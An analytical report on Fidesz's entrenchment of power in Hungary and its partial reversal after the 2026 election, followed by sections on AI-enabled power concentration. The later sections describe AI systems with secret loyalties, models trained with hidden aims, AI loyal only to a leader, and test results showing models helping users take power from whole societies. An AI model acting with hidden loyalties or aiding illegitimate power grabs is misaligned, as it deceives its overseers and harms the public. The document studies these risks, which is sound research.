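Fidesz first used its two-thirds majority to remove obstacles. The old constitution required four fifths of parliament to approve the procedure for drafting a new one, but two thirds could delete that clause, and Fidesz did. Nominating constitutional judges had required agreement among most of the parties, and Fidesz changed the rule so that the governing majority could choose them alone. When the Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive tax in autumn 2010, parliament took away most of the court's power to review tax and budget laws. After these changes, the court was less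 likely to block later laws.

In April 2011 parliament adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, with votes only from Fidesz and its ally, the Christian Democrats. It left many subjects to "cardinal laws", which only a two-thirds majority can change, so a later government with an ordinary majority would have to keep Fidesz's policies and appointees in those areas. Kim Lane Scheppele, a Princeton scholar who has studied Hungary for decades, says in Democracy Paradox's *Kim Lane Scheppele on Hungary's Narrow Path Back to Democracy* (2026) that many of these laws had nothing to do with the basic structure of the state and simply rewarded Orbán's associates.

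Fidesz then turned to the ordinary courts. In 2011 it cut judges' retirement age to 62 to force out senior ones, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026). A new judicial office, headed by the wife of a leading Fidesz politician, could fill the vacancies. In 2013 the government lifted the age limit so that five of its preferred constitutional judges could stay. With friendlier courts, it had less reason to fear challenges to its other laws.

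A new electoral law followed in December 2011. It reduced parliament to 199 seats and filled 106 of them from single-member constituencies, whose boundaries Fidesz redrew. It also abolished the second round of voting, which had given opposition parties a chance to unite behind one candidate after the first. A new rule called winner compensation gives a party extra list votes for winning constituencies by a wide margin. If its candidate wins by 20,000 votes to 12,000, the party's national list also gets the 7,999 votes the candidate did not need to win. These changes made it easier for Fidesz to keep the two-thirds majority on which its other changes depended.

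Control of the media took longer. In 2010 parliament set up a Media Council whose members serve nine years, and Fidesz chose all of them. Businessmen close to the government bought newspapers, radio stations and websites. In 2018 the owners of more than 400 outlets gave them to a single foundation, and the government exempted the merger from competition review. Le Taurillon's *Au lendemain des élections législatives historiques de 2026 en Hongrie* cites a Reporters Without Borders estimate that such purchases gave Fidesz control of about 80% of the resources in the Hungarian media market. Opposition parties got five minutes of airtime before an election.

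The government also moved most public universities and large amounts of state property into foundations with boards it had appointed. These boards could stay in place even if the government lost an election. From 2022 Orbán often ruled by decree under a state of emergency, which he justified by the war in Ukraine.

### Votes, seats and a democracy index

| Election | Winner | Share of list vote | Seats | Share of seats | Winner's bonus, in points |
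|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 52.7% | 263 of 386 | 68.1% | 15.4 |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 44.9% | 133 of 199 | 66.8% | 21.9 |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49.3% | 133 of 199 | 66.8% | 17.5 |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54.1% | 135 of 199 | 67.8% | 13.7 |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53.2% | 141 of 199 | 70.9% | 17.7 |

Fidesz inherited the winner's bonus, which was 15 points under the old rules. Its own rules mattered most in 2014, when its vote share fell by almost eight points but its seat share fell by only about one. It won 133 of 199 seats, the minimum for a two-thirds majority. Scheppele estimated at the time that winner compensation alone was worth six seats. If she was right, Fidesz needed that rule to keep its power to change the constitution. A proportional split among the parties that entered parliament would have given it about 93 seats, short of a majority, although people might have voted differently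 under such a system.

Fidesz lost its two-thirds majority in by-elections in early 2015 and did not regain it until 2018. During those three years it failed to pass a constitutional amendment on migration. But its earlier changes acted as a ratchet, staying in force because the opposition had far too few votes to repeal them.

The best-known measure of the overall decline comes from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that combines the judgments of many country experts. On its liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, Hungary fell from roughly 0.7 in 2010 to a little under 0.4 in 2020. V-Dem has classed the country as an electoral autocracy since 2018. The uncertainty interval for Hungary's scores extends several hundredths either way. The average fall was about 0.03 a year, so a single year's change could easily be measurement error, but the fall over the decade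 is too large to explain that way. The intervals do not account for a bias shared by many experts, which would make the scores wrong in the same direction.

### The Frankenstate

In *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013), Scheppele explained why outsiders who inspected Hungary's laws one at a time could miss their combined effect. She described a Frankenstate as a state "composed from various perfectly reasonable pieces" that interact horribly. International bodies often judge governments with a checklist, such as whether the country has a constitutional court, an independent central bank or limits on public debt. A government can answer each criticism by naming a respectable democracy with a similar rule.

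Hungary's budget rules show how separate measures can interact. The Fundamental Law created a three-member Budget Council that can veto the annual budget. Many countries have a fiscal council, though usually a weaker one. The president can dissolve parliament if it has not passed a budget by 31 March, which gives politicians a reason to finish on time. Council members serve terms of at least six years, longer than a parliament, and long terms usually protect officials from political pressure. Together, these rules mean that council members appointed during one parliament could veto the budget in the next, and the president could then dissolve that parliament if it missed the deadline.

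If an opposition party wins an ordinary majority, Fidesz's appointees on the council can refuse its budget, and a president chosen by Fidesz can then call a new election. Together, the three clauses come close to giving Fidesz the power to remove a government that voters have just elected, though no single clause does so.

An analyst can test whether particular combinations of rules do damage. This answers the objection that every constitution contains rules that could do damage in combination, and that a critic can always imagine bad enough officials. For example, the analyst can ask what a new government with 55% of the seats could change, who could stop it and when those people's terms end. In Hungary before 2026, such a government could have passed ordinary laws but not changed the cardinal laws or the constitution, and Fidesz had chosen most of the officials who could obstruct it.

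The argument that these rules always protect the people who wrote them is weaker. Long terms and two-thirds laws did favour Fidesz after a narrow defeat. But the electoral system favours whichever party wins by a good margin, and Fidesz expected to be that party.

### When allies can no longer remove a leader

A ruling party's own members might be able to stop its leader when the opposition cannot. *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models the relationship between a dictator and the allies who govern with him. The dictator can use his position to gain power at their expense, and they try to deter him by threatening a coup.

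The allies cannot observe the leader's moves perfectly. They might see him dismiss a general without knowing whether the general was corrupt or merely independent. If they stage a coup at every suspicious sign, they will sometimes run that danger to remove a leader who has done nothing wrong. But if they wait for certainty, he will get away with some power grabs, each of which makes a later coup less likely to succeed.

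The point at which the threat stops being credible depends on what the allies expect from each choice. In a simplified version of the argument, let *W* be the value to them of a successful coup, *L* the value of a failed one, and *S* the value of doing nothing. If *p* is the chance of success, a coup is worth attempting only when

*p* > (*S* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*)

With invented values of 10 for *W*, 0 for *L* and 4 for *S*, the allies need a chance of success above 40%. If that chance starts at 70% and falls by 5 points with each grab, it reaches 40% after six grabs, and the leader no longer has to fear the allies.

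But each grab also takes something from the allies, so they have less to lose. If each grab reduces *S* by 0.2, the chance of success they need falls by 2 percentage points, and the threat lasts until the tenth grab. By then the actual chance and the chance they need are both 20%, and doing nothing is worth half what it was at the start. Small, hidden steps help the leader because his allies may not realise how far their chance of success has fallen until it is too low.

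Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the leader's allies can still restrain him by threatening to remove him, and established once they no longer can. A leader who survives the dangerous early period becomes much harder for his allies to remove, which helps explain why some dictators fall within months while others last for decades.

Hungary fits the second half of this model better than the first. Orbán's allies knew about most of his moves because they voted for them in parliament, though they probably knew less about how he distributed contracts and wealth. Also, nobody threatened a coup, so the nearest equivalent was a powerful insider defecting.

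Two insiders broke with Orbán, with very different results. Lajos Simicska, an old friend who had run Fidesz's finances and owned much of the friendly press, did so in 2015. He turned his newspapers and television channel against the government and supported a rival party, Jobbik. After Fidesz won again in 2018, he closed or sold most of his media, while other businessmen took over his role. Svolik's model predicts this outcome for an ally who acts too late.

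Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, broke with the party in February 2024 and removed Orbán two years later by winning over voters, whose support is not part of the allies' calculation above. By the model's standard, Orbán was probably established by then, but only against his allies.

### Was it gradual?

Democratic erosion in Hungary was only partly gradual, though it is usually described that way. Fidesz went from 42% of the seats to 68% in a single election, and within a year it had replaced the constitution. Scheppele told Democracy Paradox that most of the entrenchment took place in the first three years. People also noticed the changes as they happened. The media law drew international criticism within weeks, and the opposition objected to the new constitution before it passed.

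So the first of the five premises, that each step is too small to provoke a response, was false for the most important steps. The opposition and foreign critics did respond, but the opposition lacked the seats to block those steps and foreign critics lacked the authority. In salami tactics, by contrast, the defender could stop any single step.

Acting early also gave Orbán time to regain support before the next election. According to Scheppele, his popularity had fallen to about 20% two years after he took office, when people could see what he was doing. Yeung's respondents could vote out a governor at several points, but Hungarians had to wait until 2014. By then Orbán had recovered enough to win with 45% of the vote under his own electoral law.

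The process later became more gradual. Fidesz amended the Fundamental Law fifteen times, roughly once a year, and Scheppele says it adjusted the electoral law before every election. The media purchases took most of a decade. These steps were smaller because Fidesz already controlled most of what it needed and mainly had to maintain that control.

### What the European Union did

European institutions recognized the pattern, but by then most of the entrenchment had already happened. The European Commission asked for changes to the media law in January 2011 and obtained minor ones. The EU's Court of Justice found the lower retirement age unlawful in 2012. In July 2013, three years after the changes began, the European Parliament assessed them together and concluded that the repeated rewriting of Hungary's constitution and laws formed a systemic trend incompatible with the EU's values.

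The court's ruling had little effect because it came late and covered one law. The court treated the forced retirements as age discrimination, which made them easier to prove illegal but left out their effect on judicial independence. Judges could return, but others had taken many of their posts, especially the senior ones. Scheppele later proposed that the Commission bundle related violations into a single "systemic" case so the court could judge them together, but the Commission mostly kept bringing separate cases.

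The EU's strongest political sanction is suspending a member state's voting rights under Article 7 of its treaty. The European Parliament started the Article 7 procedure against Hungary in September 2018. As Portfolio's *Megszületett a várva várt döntés* (2026) explains, suspension was never realistic, because every other member state must first agree that there has been a serious and persistent breach. Poland's government, which faced the same procedure, promised to protect Hungary, and for years Hungary did the same for Poland.

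Withholding money proved more effective. At the end of 2022 the member states suspended about €6.3 billion in funding because of problems with public procurement, corruption and conflicts of interest. This required only a qualified majority, so one friendly government could not block it. In December 2023 Hungary regained access to a separate €10.2 billion after changing some of its judicial rules. The Commission announced this the day before a summit at which EU leaders needed Hungary not to veto membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission denied any connection, but Hungary's veto plainly gave it bargaining power.

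The financial pressure won some concessions from Orbán, twelve years after his first constitutional changes. It may also have contributed to his defeat by weakening the economy, but its effect is hard to separate from those of inflation and corruption. For most of the period, the institutions that recognised the problem lacked a remedy that was both quick and strong, and the governments that could have supplied one did not agree to do so.

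### The 2026 election

Before the 2018 election, László Kövér, a founder of Fidesz, predicted that after four more successful years in government "much of what we have done will become irreversible". Fidesz governed for eight more years, then lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Magyar's party, Tisza. Tisza won 53.2% of the list vote and Fidesz 38.6%, on a record turnout of 79%. The final count gave Tisza 141 of the 199 seats and Fidesz 52, according to Report's *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (2026). Fidesz won 10 constituencies, down from 87 in 2022, and Orbán conceded quickly.

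Scheppele attributes the result mainly to the economy. Inflation had reached 17% to 20%, public services were failing, and Magyar persuaded voters that corruption was the reason. He also understood the electoral system. She estimates that a rural vote counted two to three times as much as an urban one, because Orbán had assumed that the countryside would stay loyal. Magyar visited about 700 rural places in two years. His supporters formed more than 2,500 local groups, which partly made up for his lack of money and media coverage.

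The electoral rules that had protected Fidesz then increased its losses. A proportional split among the three parties in the new parliament would have given Tisza about 109 seats, enough to govern but 24 short of two thirds. Bluewin's *Magyar's party wins two-thirds majority* (2026) points out that the Constitutional Court could have blocked the reforms of a government without two thirds. The seat bonus that Fidesz had created for itself gave Tisza that majority, and with it the power to dismantle the rest of what Fidesz had built.

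### What the new government has undone

In June, Tisza limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting past service, according to Bayer (2026) in *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn*. Orbán has served twenty years, so the limit bars him from returning to the post. In July, parliament passed a larger amendment by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz and its ally boycotted the vote. The amendment removed President Tamás Sulyok and four constitutional judges, including the head of the court, according to Zaikova in *The Hungarian Parliament has removed the president*. Scheppele says it also turned many laws that required a two-thirds majority back into ordinary laws, so future governments can change policy with a simple majority.

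The government has abolished the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán had set up to investigate foreign influence, and begun to rebuild the public broadcaster. ČT24's *Magyarova očista přináší první výsledky, ale i nové otázky* reports that the government has dissolved sixteen of the asset foundations and returned property with a book value of 1.28 trillion forints to the state. In October the EU ended the 2022 funding suspension, but by then only €4.2 billion was still recoverable. The Commission has found that Hungary met 126 of the 127 conditions for €10 billion in recovery funds, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Ultimele două clustere de negocieri pentru aderarea Ucrainei și Republicii Moldova, deschise*.

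Some of the most important arrangements remain. Portfolio's *Új választási rendszer jön, megszüntetné a győzteskompenzációt a Tisza* (2026) reported in late November that the electoral system still includes winner compensation, and that members whom the previous governing party installed for nine years still sit on the National Election Commission. A senior Tisza politician said he personally favoured abolishing the compensation rule, even though it now benefits his party. The Fundamental Law is still in force. Magyar said in December that drafting of a replacement was about to begin, according to *Hungarian Government Launching Process to Develop New Constitution* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He has promised a new constitution and electoral law by 2030. The Article 7 procedure is still open, and about €2.2 billion remains frozen over academic freedom.

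Some critics of Orbán have also criticised the speed of the changes. Human Rights Watch objected that the public had five days to comment on the July amendment, and that removing judges by setting a retirement age resembled what Fidesz did in 2011. Scheppele concedes that the removals violate the rule of law but defends them on political grounds. She says that in about fifty years, no comparable return to democracy has lasted more than five years, because the new governments left too much of the old system in place. Elections were close in her leading examples, which are Brazil after Jair Bolsonaro, Poland after the Law and Justice government and the United States after Donald Trump, but Tisza won by much more. The number of cases must also be small, so her claim is a reason for concern and not a reliable forecast. If the critics are right, Tisza is setting a precedent that a later two-thirds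 majority could use.

Whether Fidesz's accumulated power was decisive depends on the size of the defeat it had to survive. It was enough to keep Fidesz's two-thirds majority in 2014 with less than half the vote, and it would probably have preserved much of the system after a narrow loss. It did not survive a 15-point defeat, so calling it irreversible was wrong. But to undo it, Tisza needed a landslide, a leader who had learned the system from the inside, and an electoral law that happened to exaggerate his victory. If that law stays as it is, the next party to win 45% of the vote against a divided opposition could again rewrite the constitution alone.

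## People who control advanced AI

Orbán depended on thousands of people to carry out his changes, and a former insider eventually defeated him. Some researchers worry that advanced AI would let a leader do without most of these people. Nobody has yet gained control of a country this way, so the argument is a prediction. But outsiders can check parts of it, including its arithmetic, the state of the AI market and how current models respond when someone asks for help gaining power.

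### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest version of the argument. It concerns AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. The paper stresses that the systems of April 2025 fell far short of this. It expects systems that reach this level to give a small group three new advantages.

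The group could replace its staff with AI systems that obey only its leaders. Soldiers and officials can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist, which limits what even a dictator can do. An AI system trained to put the president's instructions above the law would do none of these. A leader might want such a system just for the convenience of obedient staff, and only later realise that it makes a coup possible. Writing better rules for these systems is difficult because leaders have legitimate authority, and someone has to decide in advance what a system should do when a president and a court disagree about the law.

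AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve their operator while advancing someone else's interests. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company would be best placed to arrange this, especially if AI had taken over the work of developing new AI and few humans were left to notice. Researchers have already trained models with hidden aims, but these were crude and easy to detect. Detection methods will improve too, so nobody knows whether a secret loyalty would survive a careful audit.

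Finally, a few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. That delay matters little while progress is slow, but if AI began to speed up its own development, unreleased models could become far more capable than public ones. People with exclusive access could then use them to create loyalties that outsiders lacked the tools to detect.

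### The gradual route

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes a gradual route to power in which a head of state removes the checks on his own power while working within the political system, as Orbán did. Most of the paper is about sudden seizures of power, in which someone takes control of automated weapons or secretly builds them. Those fall outside this report's question because a sudden coup is one large act.

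Governments rarely use all their legal powers, because they can't afford the staff. With cheap AI labour, a government could apply existing rules to its opponents far more thoroughly without passing new laws. AI advisers could look for legal loopholes, work out which checks to weaken, and suggest an innocent explanation for each change. Software that obeys the government could replace the staff of bodies that are supposed to restrain the government, such as an electoral commission.

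Dependence on one supplier is another danger. If most officials or officers take advice from the same AI system, whoever controls that system can slant the advice they all receive. Each office may have good reasons to adopt the system, since it might be the best one available. The dependence is also likely to be hard to reverse, because an office that has rebuilt its work around one system will find it expensive to switch.

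In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state cites national security to put all advanced AI development under a new agency, and keeps the agency's best systems for himself. His party uses them to win landslide victories. He takes selected opponents to court, stages a cyberattack that investigators blame on a foreign power, and invokes emergency powers. Eventually he can dissolve the legislature without meaningful opposition.

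Everyone would notice the creation of such an agency or the end of a legislature. The steps in between, such as individual court cases and targeted messages, are small. Much like the hidden power grabs in Svolik's model of dictators and their allies, they weaken the people who could have resisted the final step.

### Power grabs, wealth and public understanding

Hadshar has since given more weight to slow processes. *Extreme power concentration*, which she wrote for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes three dynamics that could leave a handful of people making all the important decisions about the future. First, someone could use AI to seize control of an existing institution in a power grab. Second, economic forces could make some actors rich enough to influence or bypass governments, while most people lose the bargaining power their work gives them. Third, "epistemic interference"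 could damage people's ability to understand events and act together.

Each of these risks could make the others worse. Whoever seizes a government or a leading company gains its revenue and can decide what it discloses. Wealth buys political influence, which can make a power grab easier. It also buys the computing power to analyse events faster than everyone else. A confused public is less likely to notice someone accumulating power or wealth, or to agree on a response.

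If these links are strong, the loop would mainly magnify the gains of whoever is already ahead, which is the kind of amplification that helps an actor most. Estimates of their strength are mostly guesswork. Hadshar calls epistemic interference the least studied of the three, and she told 80,000 Hours that the problem might never materialise, because AI could also make it easier to check facts. She worries that companies and governments with more data and money will have much better tools than everyone else.

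Hadshar also thinks journalists and courts may matter more than the general public, because they are supposed to keep power in check. The experiments on writing assistants give her concern some support, since they show that a biased tool can slightly shift people's opinions without their noticing. But a small shift in opinion about the death penalty is a much smaller effect than hiding a power grab from a newsroom. In response to the objection that people would distrust an AI company's product on the subject of AI companies, Hadshar argues that they would abandon a blatantly biased adviser but might keep a mildly biased one, particularly if events moved too fast to follow without it.

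Her article illustrates this with an invented company, Apex. In 2029 its AI becomes as good at AI research as human scientists, and competitors match it within months. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under one council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. The president wants to block a merger that would give Apex 60% of the computing power behind American AI, but he gives up when the council's economic models predict disaster. By 2035 Apex's systems draft most of the council's proposals, and the company's executives get their way through "thousands of subtle nudges".

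However, the executives could already have seized control of the council outright by the time the nudging starts. The decisive steps came earlier, when the government created the council and let the merger go ahead. Neither step was small, and both succeeded because they looked like a sensible response to China. In Hungary, too, the largest steps came first. The scenario therefore better illustrates how an actor could keep decisive power by small steps than how it could gain it.

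### Cheaper steps, and more of them

AI would also change the basic argument about small steps. Hadshar points out that a billionaire today cannot quickly turn money into labour, because people need training, refuse some kinds of work and become harder to coordinate as an organisation grows. An AI company can run more copies of a model as soon as it has the computing power.

This could overcome decay, which was the main obstacle in the first section's model. There the actor took one step in each round, and with 5% decay the accumulated push stalled at one sixteenth of the noise. Suppose instead that a round lasts a day and the actor takes *k* steps a day, each still worth 0.01. The push now levels off at

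0.01 × *k* / 0.05 = 0.2 × *k*

The spread of the noise stays at 3.2, so the actor can match it with sixteen steps a day. These steps move the system by a total of 0.16 a day, about a sixth of a typical random movement, so an observer who looked only at daily changes would struggle to see them. With 160 steps a day, the accumulated push would be ten times the noise, but the daily movement would be larger than a typical random one and much easier to spot. Without decay, taking ten steps a day instead of one reduces the time needed to match the noise from 10,000 days to 100.

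The calculation assumes that the hundredth step of the day works as well as the first, but it may not if the actor keeps reaching people who are already convinced. It also assumes that steps don't become easier for anyone else. If rivals can push back just as often, the two campaigns cancel out as before.

AI might also make steps more consistent. Copies of the same AI system can follow the same instructions, whereas the members of a large staff have their own aims. Consistency matters a great deal in the model, where steps in random directions mostly cancel out. But copies also share weaknesses, so a mistake or security flaw in one is probably present in all.

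Better forecasts would help an actor judge how far it can go before others react, which the intruder in Schelling's account has to guess. The actor doesn't need to forecast very far ahead if it can keep correcting its course, as the Lorenz experiment showed.

The biggest change may be that the actor needs fewer people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Any of these workers could quit or reveal a secret. If AI did the work of the allies in Svolik's model, the allies would lose their power to restrain the dictator, and no single power grab would alert them. Forethought adds that a leader could eventually replace even the people who helped him take over. Allies who foresee this have a strong reason to resist early.

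### Outgrowing the rest of the world

An actor could also become dominant simply by growing faster than everyone else. Suppose it produces 10% of the world's output and grows by 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. The actor's output is one ninth of everyone else's at the start, and this ratio is multiplied by 1.30/1.03, or 1.26, each year. The actor reaches half of world output when the ratio reaches 1:

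*t* = ln 9 / ln (1.30/1.03) = 2.197 / 0.233 ≈ 9.4 years

At the same rates, it would have 90% after about 19 years. The result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates:

| Actor's annual growth | Everyone else's annual growth | Years to go from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 9.4 |
| 30% | 20% | 27.5 |
| 10% | 3% | 33.4 |
| 5% | 3% | 114 |
| 3% | 3% | Never |

No large economy has sustained growth of 30% a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI and robots could make such growth possible by removing the need for human labour. In one of its examples, an automated factory working at full capacity can build a copy of itself in two years, and each factory devotes three quarters of its capacity to this. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years, or about 32% a year.

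Starting at 10% is also a large assumption. 80,000 Hours notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world output. Walmart, which has the largest revenue, takes in about 0.6%, and even that overstates its share because revenue includes what it pays suppliers. An actor starting from 0.6% would need about 22 years to reach half. An AI company might get a faster start by replacing workers, since about half of world output, or $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour.

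The other difficulty is maintaining the gap in growth rates. Selling the actor's technology would help its customers grow faster too, but refusing to sell would mean giving up the income from trade. 80,000 Hours says an actor trying to outgrow the world would have to accept that loss, stop its technology from spreading, and start with more than half of world output. The arithmetic above doesn't require such a large starting share. 80,000 Hours probably includes this condition because a larger economy may also grow faster, so the rest of the world could outgrow a smaller actor by working together.

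If everyone grows at the same steady rate, shares do not change, however fast the growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that this is no longer true if growth is faster than exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. They consider two economies on the same curve, with output equal to *e* raised to the power *t*², where *t* is time. The leader is one unit of time ahead, so its output relative to the follower's is

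*e*^((*t* + 1)² − *t*²) = *e*^(2*t* + 1)

On an exponential curve, a one-year lead always gives the same percentage advantage in output. That advantage grows over time if the growth rate rises and shrinks if it falls. The last column of the table shows the case of a falling growth rate, with output equal to *e* raised to the power √*t*.

| Time | Leader's advantage, steady exponential growth | Leader's advantage, accelerating growth | Leader's advantage, slowing growth |
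|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 20 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 2.7 times | 148 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 2.7 times | 1,097 times | 1.3 times |

The mathematics is correct, but a leader that starts 2.7 times as large as its rival doesn't have a small lead. A leader only a tenth of a time unit ahead starts 1% larger and is 51% larger at time 2, when the follower's output has grown 55-fold. So a small lead becomes overwhelming only if growth keeps accelerating until output is immensely larger. The leader would also have to turn its lead into a more durable advantage before growth slows and the follower starts to catch up.

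### From market share to political control

A few companies already dominate advanced AI. Forethought reported in April 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on a well-known test of difficult science questions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs, which let one company's software send requests to another's model. Even if the three split that 88% equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would be about 2,580, above the 1,800 at which American agencies call a market highly concentrated.

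A concentrated market with three leaders is different from one with a single leader, and many other companies also build language models. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models from seven American and nine Chinese developers. The two countries' models had similar average scores on two tests of knowledge. The study used models that can answer without a reasoning stage, so these scores do not compare each country's best systems. Rising costs may reduce the number of leading developers. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027.

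A large market share does not give a company power to pass laws or ignore a court. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* argues that anyone who treats concentrated influence as a danger has to explain how it becomes harmful. For a company, that means explaining how its wealth could affect political decisions, and the main link Hadshar proposes is government revenue.

Governments depend on taxing their citizens' work, which gives leaders a selfish reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most revenue came from a few AI companies, this reason would disappear and the companies would gain leverage. Hadshar compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil or diamonds often treat their people badly. By her rough figures, oil supplies about 30% of revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea.

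Norway has remained a healthy democracy. That may be because its institutions were strong before it found oil, which would be good news for other established democracies, or because it depends on oil much less than the others. Three examples are too few to show which explanation is right. A country could also respond by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. Hadshar expects some redistribution, but she thinks people who live on payments from the state have less power than workers who can strike.

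She told 80,000 Hours that elections might continue without deciding much. In her example, political parties use AI systems from large technology companies to help choose candidates, and the chosen candidates tend to be people those companies approve of. The candidates compete over who offers the most generous payments. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment. This is more plausible than a company abolishing elections, but it would only work if the parties adopted slanted systems and nobody with influence objected.

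### What developers' rules say, and what models do

Some of the rules that AI developers publish for their models' behavior deal with power. According to Martorell and colleagues, Anthropic says its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI says its models should not erode civic participation. Forethought recommends more specific rules, such as requiring models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. It also says governments should not use AI for partisan ends. Rules like these are hardest to apply in a constitutional crisis, when the parties disagree about what is legal.

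Martorell and colleagues tested how models handle such requests. They wrote 576 messages, each from a user who names a goal but no method. Some users want to gain power without taking it from anyone, while others want someone else to lose power or want to take that power for themselves. Another AI model classified each answer as a refusal or not, and its classification matched that of the majority of human judges in 88% of a sample.

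| What the user asks for | Average share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| To gain power that nobody loses | 3.1% |
| To make someone else lose power, without gaining any | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else, all cases | 23.6% |
| To take power from an individual | 13.8% |
| To take power from a whole society | 41.3% |

The models were more cautious when more people stood to lose, but they still helped with most requests to take power from a society. This doesn't show that they broke their developers' rules, because taking power in this sense can be legitimate, as when someone competes for a licence that another company holds. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning, which might have changed how often they refused.

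The differences between models probably matter more than the average, because a determined user can go to the most compliant one. One model refused only 1% of the power-related requests, while another refused 35%. Someone could also divide a plan into ordinary tasks, such as drafting a contract or analysing voters, which no model has reason to refuse. As Forethought notes, some misuse closely resembles lawful lobbying, and a pattern may become visible only over many sessions.

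The odds of a model refusing to help take power were about twice as high when the user was an AI agent. This could slow an automated campaign if the agents identify themselves. When Martorell and colleagues changed the nationalities of the user and the person affected, both American and Chinese models were slightly more willing to help others take power from Americans. This is evidence against developers favouring their own country, at least on these requests. The difference in refusal rates between the American and Chinese sides was at most 1.7 percentage points. The researchers warn that such small biases could shift power if enough people use the models, but they did not measure whether this happens.

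Refusals offer much less protection against the people who run AI companies. Some employees already have access to versions of AI systems with few safeguards, and a chief executive could demand the same access to the most advanced systems. Forethought therefore wants companies to log how their own staff use AI, give independent auditors access, and build security that even senior executives cannot bypass.

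### Could others stop it?

Competitors might catch up before the leader could use its advantage. If the actor in the growth example grew 30% a year for only five years and then slowed to 3%, its share would stop rising at 26%. Forethought replies that a leader could use a temporary advantage to buy more chips, sabotage rivals or lobby for restrictions on them. 80,000 Hours accepts that no developer could keep a large lead if using AI to improve AI had only weak effects. Hadshar adds that several evenly matched companies could still hold far too much power between them. But they would first have to agree on how to use it, and companies with different aims partly cancel out one another's efforts.

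Governments could also intervene by taxing a company, breaking it up or taking it over, and they have police to enforce the decision. This is a serious obstacle for an ambitious executive, but it offers no protection if the head of state is the one gaining power. Hadshar points out that a president could put personally loyal AI systems into the armed forces even if many equally capable companies competed to supply them. Closer government supervision of AI companies could make this easier by giving officials more control over the technology.

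A slow process also gives people time to respond. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she would expect institutions to cope if change continued at its usual speed, but she doubts it will. She also thinks workers may gain leverage for a while, because manual work could become more valuable before robots can do it. When her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, pressed her on why today's elites would let a few people take their power, Hadshar answered that they may be distracted by war or unemployment, unable to tell a permanent loss of power from ordinary corruption, or content because their investments are making them rich.

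Hungary's experience supports both sides of this argument. For years, extra time did little to help opponents who lacked the votes or authority to stop Fidesz, but Magyar eventually used it to build a movement, and Orbán left office when he lost the election. An actor who intends to stay in power even after losing an election would need a way to ignore the result.

That last step may still require force. Hadshar replies that very little force might be enough, because coups often succeed when their leaders convince everyone else that they have already won. In 1967, for example, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin. But successful coups are extremely rare in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to obey the constitution. Replacing soldiers with machines could remove this protection, but armed forces usually adopt new technology slowly. 80,000 Hours cites a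 forecast that gave a 30% chance that by 2030 any G20 country would have fielded a lethal weapon that operates with no human involvement.

As long as humans make up most of the police and army, a government can still seize the assets of even an extremely rich company. The company's power is therefore not decisive unless it has enough influence over the government to prevent this. A head of state already commands the armed forces, so the danger in that case depends on whether soldiers could still refuse orders. Forethought recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armed forces use AI from several independent suppliers to develop their systems.

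## Loss of human influence that nobody plans

People could also lose control of their institutions without anyone wanting it, if many organisations each hand a little more work to AI for their own reasons. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, is the best-known account of how this might happen. It is a prediction, and it assumes that AI will eventually do nearly all cognitive work better than people.

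The effects accumulate only if something makes the steps tend to point the same way, because steps in random directions mostly cancel out. In the first section's model without decay, even if only 60% of a million steps of 0.01 go one way and the rest go the other, they move the system by 2,000, while the noise typically moves it by about 1,000 over the same period.

Kulveit and colleagues think this shared direction will come from competition. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates the idea with an imaginary hammer company. The owner would rather keep the staff, but a competitor buys robots that work faster and cost less, and most customers want the cheapest hammer. The owner must replace the staff or go out of business.

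### Why institutions serve people

According to Kulveit and colleagues, economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because these institutions need people to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and for over a century around 60% of GDP has gone to paying for labour. People can buy coffee because farmers and baristas want wages, and because customers have wages to spend. If AI did the work, strikes would lose their force, and most of the money now paid for labour would stop going to workers unless governments redistributed it.

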